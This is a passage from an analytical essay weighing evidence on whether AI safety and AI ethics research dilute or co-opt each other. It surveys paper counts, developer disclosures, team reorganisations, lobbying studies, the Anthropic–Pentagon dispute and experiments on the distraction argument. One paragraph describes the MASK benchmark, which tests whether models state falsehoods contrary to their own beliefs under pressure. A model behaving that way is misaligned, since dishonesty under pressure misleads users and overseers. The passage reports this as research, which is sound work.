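On the safety side, however, 13 of the 38 bridging papers take up public oversight. One calls for audit-reporting standards that are independent of the audited companies. Many ethics scholars want something close to this and suspect safety researchers of ignoring it. The numbers are too small for either comparison to be strong evidence. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found no significant difference between the fields on any of their fifteen themes.

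### Signs of dilution

For people who fear dilution, the most striking result is that none of the 59 bridging papers deals with adversarial robustness, a system's ability to withstand deliberate attempts to make it fail. The topic features in 20.19 per cent of disengaged papers, and at that rate about twelve bridging papers would have dealt with it. This fits one form of dilution, in which people who combine the fields discuss values and governance and leave the engineering to others.

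However, the zero is partly a result of how the model sorted the papers. Under its instructions, combining a fairness metric with a robustness technique did not by itself count as integrating the fields. Even showing that poor robustness leads to discrimination was not enough. The model would therefore have classified an engineer's paper as disengaged if it did this kind of joint work without presenting it as a meeting of two fields.

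Technical methods also seem to be less common in ethics papers outside the disengaged mode. Methods for measuring and reducing unfair outcomes appear in 29.71 per cent of disengaged papers, compared with 18 to 25 per cent of papers in the other three modes. For methods that make systems transparent or explainable, the figures are 18.62 per cent and 3 to 10 per cent. These differences are not individually statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but nearly all the technical categories follow the same pattern.

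Confrontational papers follow the pattern too, although they are not attempts to merge the fields. Writing about the relationship between the fields, whether friendly or hostile, apparently tends to be about values and institutions. This conclusion is weaker than the claim that merging drives out technical work.

Catastrophe remains a common subject. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 44 per cent of bridging papers discuss how to anticipate or frame catastrophe, about the same share as among confrontational papers and twice the share among coexistence papers. Some of this discussion is sceptical, including criticism of the assumption that more computing power always means more potential harm, but it shows that the topic still has people's attention. The lack of research on risks from many AI systems acting together, for example by colluding, is more worrying. Only six of the 163 papers address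 these risks.

### Whether the gap is closing

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh converted each paper into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared safety and ethics papers year by year. The two sets have grown more similar, mainly because safety papers have moved towards the average ethics paper.

This is the only result in either study that points directly to merging, but it is hard to interpret. It would fit co-optation, dilution or successful cooperation, as would the wider use of the word "sociotechnical". Safety papers might also have moved because both fields now study chatbots. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh add that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more alike.

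According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), conferences accepted 34 safety papers in 2020, or 0.5 per cent of the total, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 per cent. The number more than tripled between 2023 and 2024. If a broad agenda has diluted safety research, it did so while the field was growing very fast.

The thirty-eightfold growth of the literature labelled "safety" does not show that research on loss of control grew at the same rate. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted their collection by type of risk and recorded brittle internal representations, a fairly ordinary engineering fault, 127 times and the design of biological, chemical or nuclear weapons 21 times. The literature could therefore have grown this much while adding only a little to the part that catastrophic-risk researchers care about most.

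Very little of the growth in safety research took place where ethics researchers publish. *Whose Safety?* reports that 97.1 per cent of safety papers appeared at mainstream conferences and only 63 papers at the three that specialise in ethics. Research on racial harm remained rare at mainstream conferences. Of the 3,307 papers on safety or ethics at the four machine-learning conferences that publish most safety research, 30 focused on race.

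Ethics scholars have reason to complain about those priorities, but the pattern looks more like neglect than co-optation. Research on race kept its share of the ethics literature while safety research grew, so there is no sign that ethics researchers abandoned the subject to work on safety.

Keeping the fields apart has not protected structural questions from neglect either. Chen feared that uniting the fields would favour problems an audit can handle over objections to workplace surveillance. In the collection that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted, bias in automated decisions already came up 843 times, and the algorithmic management and surveillance of workers only 22 times. Catastrophic-risk research had hardly any influence on this imbalance, which developed within ethics research.

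### What keeps researchers apart

In August 2026, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues reported a survey of 93 experts and interviews with 17 in *Studying People to Study AI*. They mainly asked why so few researchers study AI's effects on people directly, through experiments, interviews or fieldwork, but many of the answers concern the divide between the two groups of researchers, which can't be explained from publications alone.

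The experts rated four scenarios for risk and for how soon the harm would occur. Technical, sociotechnical and governance researchers largely agreed about the risks, and the group as a whole rated both biased decisions and human extinction at the high end. Governance researchers expected all the harms sooner than the others did, which was the only clear disagreement. The agreement about risk is surprising because much of the public quarrel is about which harms deserve to be taken seriously.

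The sample helps to explain this result. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly among people who had attended the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a body set up to bring the fields together. People who think the other field is a waste of time probably did not attend. Of the 93 participants, 77 identified with more than one research area.

Even in this friendly group, technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than the others and valued research with human participants less than sociotechnical researchers did. Some had reasonable concerns that experiments on how people use AI can be badly designed, and that developers may update a model before a slow study of it is finished. Others were put off by the messiness of data from people, or by the low prestige of such work among their colleagues.

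Money also affects which projects researchers choose. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Another had planned a $300,000 study of how people's brains respond when they work with AI, but had to abandon it after losing a grant. A young researcher can see that computational work is safer for a career, whatever they think about extinction. One doctoral student described slipping social questions into a thesis while making it look like ordinary AI research, because the adviser cared only about better benchmark scores.

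Bo and colleagues warn that pressure to include people in safety research could lead to "human-washing", in which researchers add participants to make a study look well grounded without doing the work properly. This would be a form of co-optation, since the method would no longer serve its purpose. They do not measure how often this happens, although some interviewees already thought that existing studies failed to answer their research questions.

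Several interviewees liked the joint conference but felt that it still belonged more to safety than to ethics. One governance researcher said "the safety groups have money and presence". A sociotechnical researcher thought the attempt to connect the fields "didn't quite work this year". These are individual impressions, but they point to an imbalance between the fields. Where safety groups supply most of the money, ethics researchers are under pressure to adapt their work, so co-optation is a more immediate danger than dilution.

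## Whether developers' conduct matches their language

A critic who says developers have co-opted AI ethics needs evidence that they have adopted its language without changing their priorities. Researchers have looked for evidence of both in company documents, scientific papers, test reports and news coverage. They have found less of the language than the charge of co-optation implies, and a good deal of evidence about the priorities.

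### What developers write

The most detailed count, by Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) in *Competing visions of ethical AI*, covers OpenAI. They searched for "ethics", "ethical" and related words in 424 articles from the company's website and 180 of its research publications, dating from December 2015 to July 2025. Only 16 of the articles (3.8 per cent) contained any of these words, and 11 of those had a single mention. The article with the most mentions announced a new chief compliance officer and used "ethics" only in his previous job title at Uber.

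In 2024, the peak year, such words appeared seven times on the website, compared with 687 uses of "safe" or "safety" and 386 of "risk". OpenAI had filed 52 research articles under the heading "ethics and safety", but only seven mentioned ethics in the text.

The research publications used ethics words more often, in 31 of 180 cases (17.2 per cent). The three that used them most date from 2018 to 2020, and two of them had co-authors from outside OpenAI. Wilfley and colleagues think that academic partners encourage the company to discuss ethics openly. The papers' subjects may also matter, since ethics comes up naturally in work on misuse, social science and trust.

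Wilfley and colleagues say they found "significant ethics washing". This is an odd reading of their numbers, because ethics washing requires a company to use ethical language, and OpenAI hardly does. They also write that the company increasingly omits such language, although it was rare on the website from the start and most common in 2024. Their counts better support another of their claims, that OpenAI has absorbed ethics into "safety".

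The worry about co-optation applies better to OpenAI's use of "safety" than to the vocabulary of AI ethics, which the company seldom uses and so can hardly be taking over. OpenAI can treat the problems that ethics scholars study as parts of "safety" and then decide which parts deserve work. Catastrophic-risk researchers make nearly the same complaint about the word.

Language about participation is easier to find. For *What is Safety?* (2026), De, Lima and Zou read 75 documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, found by searching the companies' websites for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability". They used critical discourse analysis, a method of close reading for how language assigns authority and blame.

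One of their examples shows how a word can come to require less of developers. OpenAI wrote that everyone affected by AI should have "a significant say" in its development, and that releasing its systems gradually had helped bring people into the conversation. On this account, people participate by using ChatGPT. When ethics scholars call for participation, they usually mean that people should share in the decisions, and ChatGPT users have no vote on what OpenAI releases next.

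De and colleagues also found that the companies wrote at length about who should prevent harm, naming users, governments and civil society as well as themselves, but were vague about who is accountable for harm that has already happened. Google advised governments to be cautious about changing AI liability law. In the same document, it conceded that leaving some decisions to companies alone would be undemocratic.

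De and colleagues are less convincing when they cite Anthropic's request for "surgical" regulation as resistance to constraints. Anthropic was also urging governments to act promptly, and the reason it gave for narrow rules was that people might otherwise come to associate preventing catastrophe with burdensome or illogical regulation. This is a political version of the dilution worry, and many people with no financial stake in an AI company share it. The argument is also convenient for a company that would have to follow the rules, and the document does not show which motive matters more.

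This kind of reading is limited because a search for "accountability" will turn up documents that talk about accountability, and other readers might interpret them differently. De and colleagues did not search for "ethics" or "sociotechnical", and Wilfley and colleagues report no count for "sociotechnical". Neither study therefore shows that developers use "sociotechnical" more than they used to, though Chen and Metcalf give individual examples.

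### What company researchers study

Published research is a better guide to priorities, because producing it takes staff and computing power. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared papers on generative AI from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with papers from six American universities. Their collection runs from January 2020 to March 2025 and includes 1,178 papers on safety and reliability.

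The companies devoted 16 per cent of their output to these subjects, compared with 12 per cent at the universities, and concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Strauss and colleagues state in their summary that only academics now work on ethics and bias. In the body of the paper, they say that such research is far more prominent at universities. This weaker claim is safer because their chart of paper counts leaves out any category with fewer than about ten papers, so a company could have published several papers on bias that the chart doesn't show.

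They also searched titles and abstracts for words associated with risks that arise once people are using a system. The table gives some of their counts, each with its share of the group's generative AI papers. They divided credit for papers with authors from several institutions, which left 3,578 university papers and 1,527 company papers.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers | University share | Company share |
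|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Influence on behaviour | 16 | 6 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 0.8% | 1.6% |

Across all the subjects Strauss and colleagues searched for, the shares were 6 per cent at universities and 4 per cent at companies. They call the companies' neglect severe, but on these figures the universities are not much better. The two groups differed more on particular subjects. Relative to their output, company researchers wrote about misinformation a third as often as academics did, and about accuracy twice as often. "Accuracy" here covers problems such as invented facts and coding errors, which annoy paying customers, whereas misinformation mostly harms people who are not customers.

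Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and an "x-risk" ideology that directs attention to the model's own future dangers. The table fits the commercial explanation better. A company guided by fear of catastrophe would have good reason to study persuasion, which bears on loss of control as well as misinformation. Yet in more than five years the companies published about six papers on influence over behaviour, a category that included persuasion, flattery and addictive design.

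The counts are rough. A paper on predicting share prices counts under "finance", and only 18 per cent of the finance papers were about safety. The collection also leaves out system cards, which describe developers' tests of a new model, and research that companies did not publish. Google DeepMind in particular may have begun publishing less for competitive reasons. So the figures show what companies chose to share with other researchers up to early 2025, which may differ from what they studied.

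### What developers report about their own models

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) fill part of this gap in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, which does examine system cards. They collected 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model, and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. They looked for evaluations of bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of the people who prepare data and moderate content.

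Developers' reporting on these subjects was sparse and often superficial, and their reporting on bias and environmental impact was declining. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously.

Outsiders can find out some of what developers don't disclose. For example, anyone with access to a model can test whether it writes warmer references for men than for women. But they can't work out from the model's answers what its developer paid the workers who labelled violent text, or how much electricity training used, so the public depends on developers to disclose these facts.

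Reuel and colleagues also interviewed developers, who said that such disclosures get low priority unless they help sell the product or a law requires them. This is probably the most useful evidence for ethics scholars in these studies, because it comes from the people who make the decisions and explains the pattern without assuming bad faith. An engineer may care a great deal about bias and still spend the week before a release on tests a customer has asked for.

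A company may test for bias without reporting the results, so a drop in reporting need not mean a drop in testing. Ethics scholars would still object, because outsiders cannot use unreported results to hold the company responsible.

Reuel and colleagues excluded evaluations by bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, because these evaluations dealt with subjects such as biological weapons. Their study therefore cannot show whether tests for catastrophic risk replaced tests for bias. Developers could have added tests for catastrophic risk and lost interest in tests for bias for unrelated reasons.

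### Which teams survive

Companies rarely publish how many people work on ethics, so outsiders rely on scattered figures. By May 2026, Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page listed 25 posts by the team of that name, 26 by the economics team, 51 by the alignment team, and 38 by the Frontier Red Team, which tests how dangerous the company's models could be. On a generous count that includes economics, research on society had produced as many posts as alignment. That seems too many for the research to be just for show, but a post can be anything from a major study to a short note, and the counts don't show whether the research changed a product.

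In March 2026 the company brought three of these groups, the Frontier Red Team, Societal Impacts and Economic Research, together in a new Anthropic Institute. Anthropic says the staff are engineers, economists and social scientists. The institute has about 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*, and it studies subjects ranging from jobs to how people could keep control of AI systems that improve themselves.

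This is sociotechnical AI safety on a small scale, inside a developer, and either worry could come true there. The company might value the economists' work mainly for its publicity, or the red team might end up writing about employment. Anthropic says the institute's purpose is to inform the public and work with outsiders, and its description doesn't mention any power to delay a release.

In August 2026, Google was preparing to move about 90 people who work on AI responsibility out of DeepMind and into global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. Some staff feared that the team would become less independent and less able to identify risks in new models, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026).

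The 90 people Google moved out of DeepMind also assess whether its Gemini models could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, according to Darth Sahara's (2026) *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, on the Russian technology site iXBT. The move brought catastrophic-risk work closer to the lobbyists along with the team's other work, so it did not single out ethics.

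Something similar may have happened at OpenAI. Its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left less than a year after joining, one of several prominent departures that summer, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* (2026). The *Financial Times* reported that in July the company disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. But OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin's update to the story in *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

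These events fit poorly with the idea that developers neglect ethics because they are devoted to preventing catastrophe. If that were the reason, they would protect their catastrophic-risk teams. Both kinds of team seem vulnerable to the same commercial pressures, which gives the two fields a reason to cooperate even if they dislike each other's research. The evidence is thin, though, because a reorganisation can leave the work unchanged and people leave jobs for many reasons.

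### Counting capture in the news

Critics also judge companies by how they influence regulation. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms through which AI companies bend regulation or public debate to their interests. These include lobbying, political donations, ethics washing, hiring former officials, sponsoring research and misinterpreting laws.

They applied the list to 100 news articles and found 249 instances. The most common kinds were attempts to influence debate and "elusion of law", their term for breaking laws or interpreting them in contentious ways. Companies and officials most often argued that regulation stifles innovation and that it is red tape.

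The findings depend heavily on how the articles were chosen. Birhane and colleagues drew 25 at random from a set of 100 they had gathered while discussing capture. The other 75 were published around three international AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. To select these, the researchers started with 24,629 search results, kept only Reuters stories, filtered the headlines for words such as "antitrust", "regulat-" and "Musk", and checked by hand that each story was relevant.

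Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles the researchers had saved and 3 per cent of the Reuters articles. For officials moving between government and industry, the figures were 24 and 5 per cent. People who study capture tend to save articles about lobbying, so the Reuters set is the better guide to ordinary news. But its low figure for lobbying could mean either that lobbying is rare or that Reuters seldom hears about it.

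The categories also required difficult judgments. Two people read each article separately, and they recorded exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common in 35. They then discussed every disagreement and agreed on a final list, which is a reasonable way to develop categories but leaves the total of 249 rather uncertain. Ethics washing is particularly hard to judge, because a news story about a company's promise may not show whether any action followed.

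Capture usually means that a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to oversee, and some of the mechanisms do not show this. For example, a story about a regulator fining a company for breaking privacy law could count as "elusion of law", even though the regulator did its job.

Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much capture occurs or whether it changes regulation. The summary on their laboratory's website omits those caveats and describes all 100 articles as published around the summits and negotiations, though only the Reuters articles were selected that way. The sample can show that companies have many ways to influence regulation. Ethics washing is only one of 27, so an ethics scholar who watches only for borrowed vocabulary will miss most of them.

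### Safety scores that rise with capability

Catastrophic-risk researchers make a similar complaint about developers. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues, several of them at the Center for AI Safety, asked whether benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, measure safety. If a "safety" score goes up whenever a model becomes more capable, a company can build a more capable model, do no safety work, and report that the model is safer.

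To test this, they first combined many models' results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model. They then measured how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability score. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly, 0 when they have no consistent relation and −1 when one reverses the other. For *n* models, with *d* as the difference between a model's two ranks, the formula is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

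Suppose five models take two safety tests, and rank 5 is the best:

| Model | Capability rank | Rank on test A | Rank on test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Q | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| R | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| S | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| T | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 2 for test A and 14 for test B, which gives correlations of 0.9 and 0.3. A developer who boasts about test A may be describing capability under another name, while a good result on test B probably took some separate effort.

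Ren and colleagues found that many real safety benchmarks resembled test A. One was TruthfulQA, a popular test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, on which more capable models tended to do better. Scores on tests of social bias were generally much less correlated with capability. This counts against the view that work on bias is the easy option for a company seeking credit for safety, since it suggests that scaling up a model does not by itself make it less biased. But a weak correlation does not make a test important or hard to pass, since even a crude filter might improve a bias score.

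A property can still be valuable when the correlation is strong. Users are better off with a model that repeats fewer falsehoods, whatever the reason. The objection is to presenting the improvement as the product of safety research.

Some of the same researchers later built a test that tries to separate honesty from accuracy. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), they first asked a model a question neutrally to find out what it believed, then pressured it to say something else. They counted a model as dishonest if it contradicted its own belief, so a false answer that the model believed was inaccurate but not dishonest. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, which a test of accuracy alone would not have shown.

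The 2024 *Safetywashing* study covers models that are now long out of date, so its correlations may no longer hold. It also shows that developers had an opportunity to make misleading claims, but not how many did so.

### Asking the public

Developers have done some things that a believer in the co-optation charge would not expect. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues at Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. They turned the popular proposals into a "constitution", a list of principles of the kind Anthropic uses to train its models. They then trained one model on the public's list and another on Anthropic's own.

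The model with the public's constitution showed slightly less bias than the other model on a standard test covering nine social categories, and did about as well on language and mathematics. At least in this case, giving outsiders some influence over a model's values did not make it less useful, so a company could not easily cite performance as a reason to refuse them that influence.

The procedure favoured proposals that people of different outlooks supported. This excluded contested ones, including a proposal that AI should put the needs of marginalised communities first, which many ethics scholars would consider one of the most important rules proposed. A vote among a representative thousand people can be fair in one sense and still leave a minority without what it needs.

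In Google DeepMind's STELA project, Stevie Bergman, Nahema Marchal and colleagues (2024) instead held discussions with four historically under-represented groups in the United States and worked with them to develop rules for AI language systems. Discussion lets people explain why a rule matters to them, and members of a small group do not have to win over a majority. But it is slower, and a few dozen people may not speak for everyone who shares their background.

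Company staff presented both lines of work at the 2023 Stanford workshop, where participants doubted that such exercises could make a developer's choices legitimate. Their doubt was reasonable, because in each project the developer decided whom to ask, what to ask about and what to do with the answers. The people consulted could suggest how a chatbot should talk about religion, for instance, but not whether the company should release it or whose work it should train on.

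According to Anthropic's March 2024 description of its Claude 3 models, the company added a principle on respect for disability rights that came from the public exercise. The consultation therefore changed a commercial product, though only by one principle, which Anthropic was free to reject. Participants had some influence, but not the power they would have had on a public panel whose decisions bound the company.

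### Whether a cost proves commitment

All of this required fairly little sacrifice. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is a more demanding test because the company stood to lose business. In July 2025, Anthropic announced an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. It later sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger national security.

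A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in October. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

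Surveillance is a central subject of AI ethics, and Anthropic is the large developer with perhaps the closest ties to catastrophic-risk research. If such companies used ethical concerns only for show, Anthropic would probably have dropped its limits on surveillance when they became expensive.

Suppose a reputation for principle is worth $50 million to a company because it attracts customers and staff. A company that cares nothing about surveillance will still accept a limit on it that costs $20 million, because it comes out $30 million ahead. If the limit costs $200 million, the company will drop it. A company that keeps the limit at that price must value it for some other reason or have misjudged the costs.

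Outsiders don't know how much Anthropic expected to gain or lose by refusing the Pentagon. The refusal may have attracted customers and researchers, and the company may not have expected so severe a response. Its persistence after the designation is therefore better evidence of commitment than its original refusal, since by then it knew much more about the consequences. Even that persistence is ambiguous, because the company's lawsuit to remove the designation is also an attempt to recover lost business.

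The limits were narrow. They covered surveillance of Americans but not of people in other countries, and Anthropic was willing to supply the military for other purposes. Khlaaf and Myers West, who object to developers' whole role in speeding up military AI, would hardly regard two exceptions as a change of priorities. The episode is also no evidence of how Anthropic treats data workers or what Google or OpenAI would have done.

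The case complicates the idea that critics can hold companies to their word. To keep its promise about surveillance, Anthropic needed some control over how customers used Claude, and the court treated Anthropic's ability to influence the models as a danger. Ethics scholars have their own reasons to be uneasy about a private company deciding what an elected government may do with a technology. Most would prefer a law against mass surveillance, which would bind the Pentagon and every supplier without depending on one company's willingness to lose a contract.

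Making a sacrifice for a principle is good evidence that a company is committed to it, but the absence of a sacrifice is weaker evidence of empty rhetoric, because the company may sincerely hold principles it has never had to sacrifice anything for. Failing to take inexpensive measures can be more damaging evidence. Publishing the results of a bias test or the wages of data workers costs very little compared with training a leading model, so developers who stop reporting on bias, or never report the wages, cannot plausibly blame the expense.

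## Whether attention to one kind of harm reduces attention to the other

The fear of dilution is one version of the distraction argument, the claim that attention to one class of AI harms reduces attention to another. Many ethics scholars hold the reverse version, that talk of catastrophe reduces attention to the harms AI is already causing. Nearly all the research has tested this reverse version.

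### How talk of extinction might distract

That version spread in 2023. In March, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and in May leading AI scientists and chief executives declared that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Nature* responded in June with an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. A House of Lords committee also said that apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

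Critics who say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms rarely explain how. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs their argument as a series of causal steps and questions each one. In one version, talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, which distract people from real harms. But the success of ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the talk of extinction. Even if the talk did attract investors, that would not show that anyone did less about biased hiring software. The paper adds that companies seem very concerned about immediate harms that could damage their brands, although developers' thin reporting on bias suggests that this concern has limits.

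Some of the dispute is about whether the catastrophe could happen. Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the technology industry, called existential risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". Häggström (2024) points out in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* that if she is right, time spent on the risk is wasted whether or not it takes anything from other problems. Some loss of attention to other harms might be justified if she is wrong.

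### A fixed pool and a growing one

Häggström describes two ways in which attention to one field could affect the other. In the first, the total attention people give to AI's possible harms is fixed, so any attention that catastrophic-risk research gains is taken from AI ethics. In the second, alarm about catastrophe makes people take AI's effects more seriously in general, so total attention grows and AI ethics receives some of the increase.

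Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles a month about the dangers of AI, 80 of them about present harms. Then catastrophe becomes a big story.

| | Catastrophe | Present harms | Total | Present harms' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 | 80 | 100 | 80% |
| After, with a fixed pool | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| After, with a growing pool | 90 | 90 | 180 | 50% |

The share of articles about present harms falls from 80% to 50% in both cases, but their number drops by 30 in one and rises by 10 in the other. If the share falls from *s* to *s*′, the number still rises as long as the total grows by a factor of more than *s*/*s*′. Here that factor is 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, so the number rises if the total grows from 100 to more than 160. An ethics scholar who complains that the share is falling and a catastrophic-risk researcher who replies that the number is rising could both be right.

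The answer may also depend on the kind of attention. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) found that as attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. If the same holds for AI, a survey that asks people how worried they are could miss a loss of attention.

### What happens when people read about extinction

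The largest test is by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Some participants read five news items about AI as an existential threat. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the items would differ in topic but not in writing style.

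Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed ratings of *immediate* harms, compared with the control group. The p-values are adjusted because, with so many hypotheses tested, a few results will look significant by chance.

| Study | Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
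|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capability | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| 2 | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| 2 | Impact | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| 3 | Capability | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Capability | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| 3 | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| 3 | Impact | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, though only the first is clearly distinguishable from zero. The headlines did raise ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third, on the five-point scale. Participants still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

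The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of immediate harms in the second study, which the distraction argument predicts and which narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The third study, which was larger, did not reproduce this fall. Its unadjusted p-value implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so any fall among its participants was probably no more than a fifth of a point on a ten-point scale. However, half the participants in the second study were British, and each participant rated one statement per type of outcome, whereas the third study recruited only Americans and had them rate every statement. The phrase "do not distract" in the paper's title is slightly stronger than Hoes and Gilardi's conclusion in the text that they found no consistent evidence of distraction.

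Ratings are also a weak test, because a participant can give everything ten out of ten, whereas a minister with one slot in the legislative timetable has to choose. The first two studies included rankings, which force a choice, but the article's conclusion is based on the ratings.

The result still changed the debate. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called it "rather definitive" and quoted Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising AI hype, who said he had been wrong about the distraction argument. Narayanan had changed his mind more than a year before the paper came out. He distinguished distraction in individual opinions, which the experiments measured, from distraction among the coalitions that influence policy. He thought the second had not happened either, because the two coalitions had often benefited from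 each other since President Biden's 2023 executive order, even though they were generally unwilling to cooperate. This is an informed judgement about politics, which the experiments did not test.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, similarly argues that the experiments count against a simple version of the distraction claim for individuals, but leave open whether distraction affects agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulation.

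### Early evidence from 2023

Before these experiments, Häggström could find only two preliminary studies. One was a survey experiment that D. Friedrich ran as a project for a course on AI safety. There were only 82 participants, all students, according to BlueDot's *Are AI safety and AI ethics memetic rivals*. Some answered questions about AI safety first and others started with AI bias, to test whether thinking about one problem would change how much people cared about the other.

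*More evidence x-risk amplifies action against current AI*, a summary of the experiment, reports a correlation of 0.28 between concern about the two subjects. People who worried about one tended to worry about the other, but concern about one explained only about 8 per cent of the variation in concern about the other. Those who started with AI safety supported policies against bias more strongly (β = 0.23). Starting with either subject did not reduce concern about the other on any of the three measures: perceived significance, support for policy and support for research funding.

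Only one of the survey's six comparisons (three measures in two directions) was significant. Six independent tests would produce at least one significant result about a quarter of the time even if the order of the questions had no effect. With about 40 people in each group, the survey could reliably detect only large differences, so its failure to find distraction is weak evidence against it. But Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment, which had 3,000 participants, points in the same direction, which makes a small spillover more believable.

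The other study was a review by Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and admits he is closer to the catastrophic-risk camp. He asked what happened to AI ethics after the open letters of spring 2023. Ethics advocates gained followers on Twitter at least as fast as before. Biden's executive order that autumn covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. At the British AI Safety Summit, however, three of the four roundtables on risk were about subjects related to catastrophe.

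Charitable funding had not stopped either. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. But foundations can take many months to arrange a grant, so the events of that spring may have had little influence on this one.

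Grunewald also used Google searches to estimate the effect of interest in existential risk on interest in other subjects, assuming that only general interest in AI influenced both. A rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and a fall of 0.3 in searches for "copyright". Most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Grunewald treats copyright as the one possible case of distraction, but the estimate for "AI ethics" was also negative, at −0.1, with an interval that excludes zero (−0.24 to −0.02).

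Searches for "AI ethics" rose by a full standard deviation after the letters. If the model is right, they would have risen slightly more without the talk of extinction. Grunewald concedes that the model is probably wrong, since other events could have moved both kinds of search. The release of GPT-4 alone drew many people's attention to AI, and separating its effect from that of the letters would require a comparison with a world that had GPT-4 but no open letters.

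### What the news covered

Judging by newer data on news coverage, talk of extinction seems to draw less attention away from other AI harms than critics often claim. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to sort 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that described negative effects of AI. The articles appeared between January 2022 and October 2024, a period that includes the open letters.

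Societal risks such as job losses and political deception appeared in 50.6 per cent of the articles, and legal and rights-related risks such as discrimination and invasions of privacy in 32.9 per cent. Existential risks, including loss of control, appeared in 7.24 per cent. Even if each of those articles had displaced one about present harms, the loss would have been modest. Right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-wing ones (9.1 against 6.8 per cent), which is some evidence against the fear that conservatives will hear nothing about AI safety except "wokeness".

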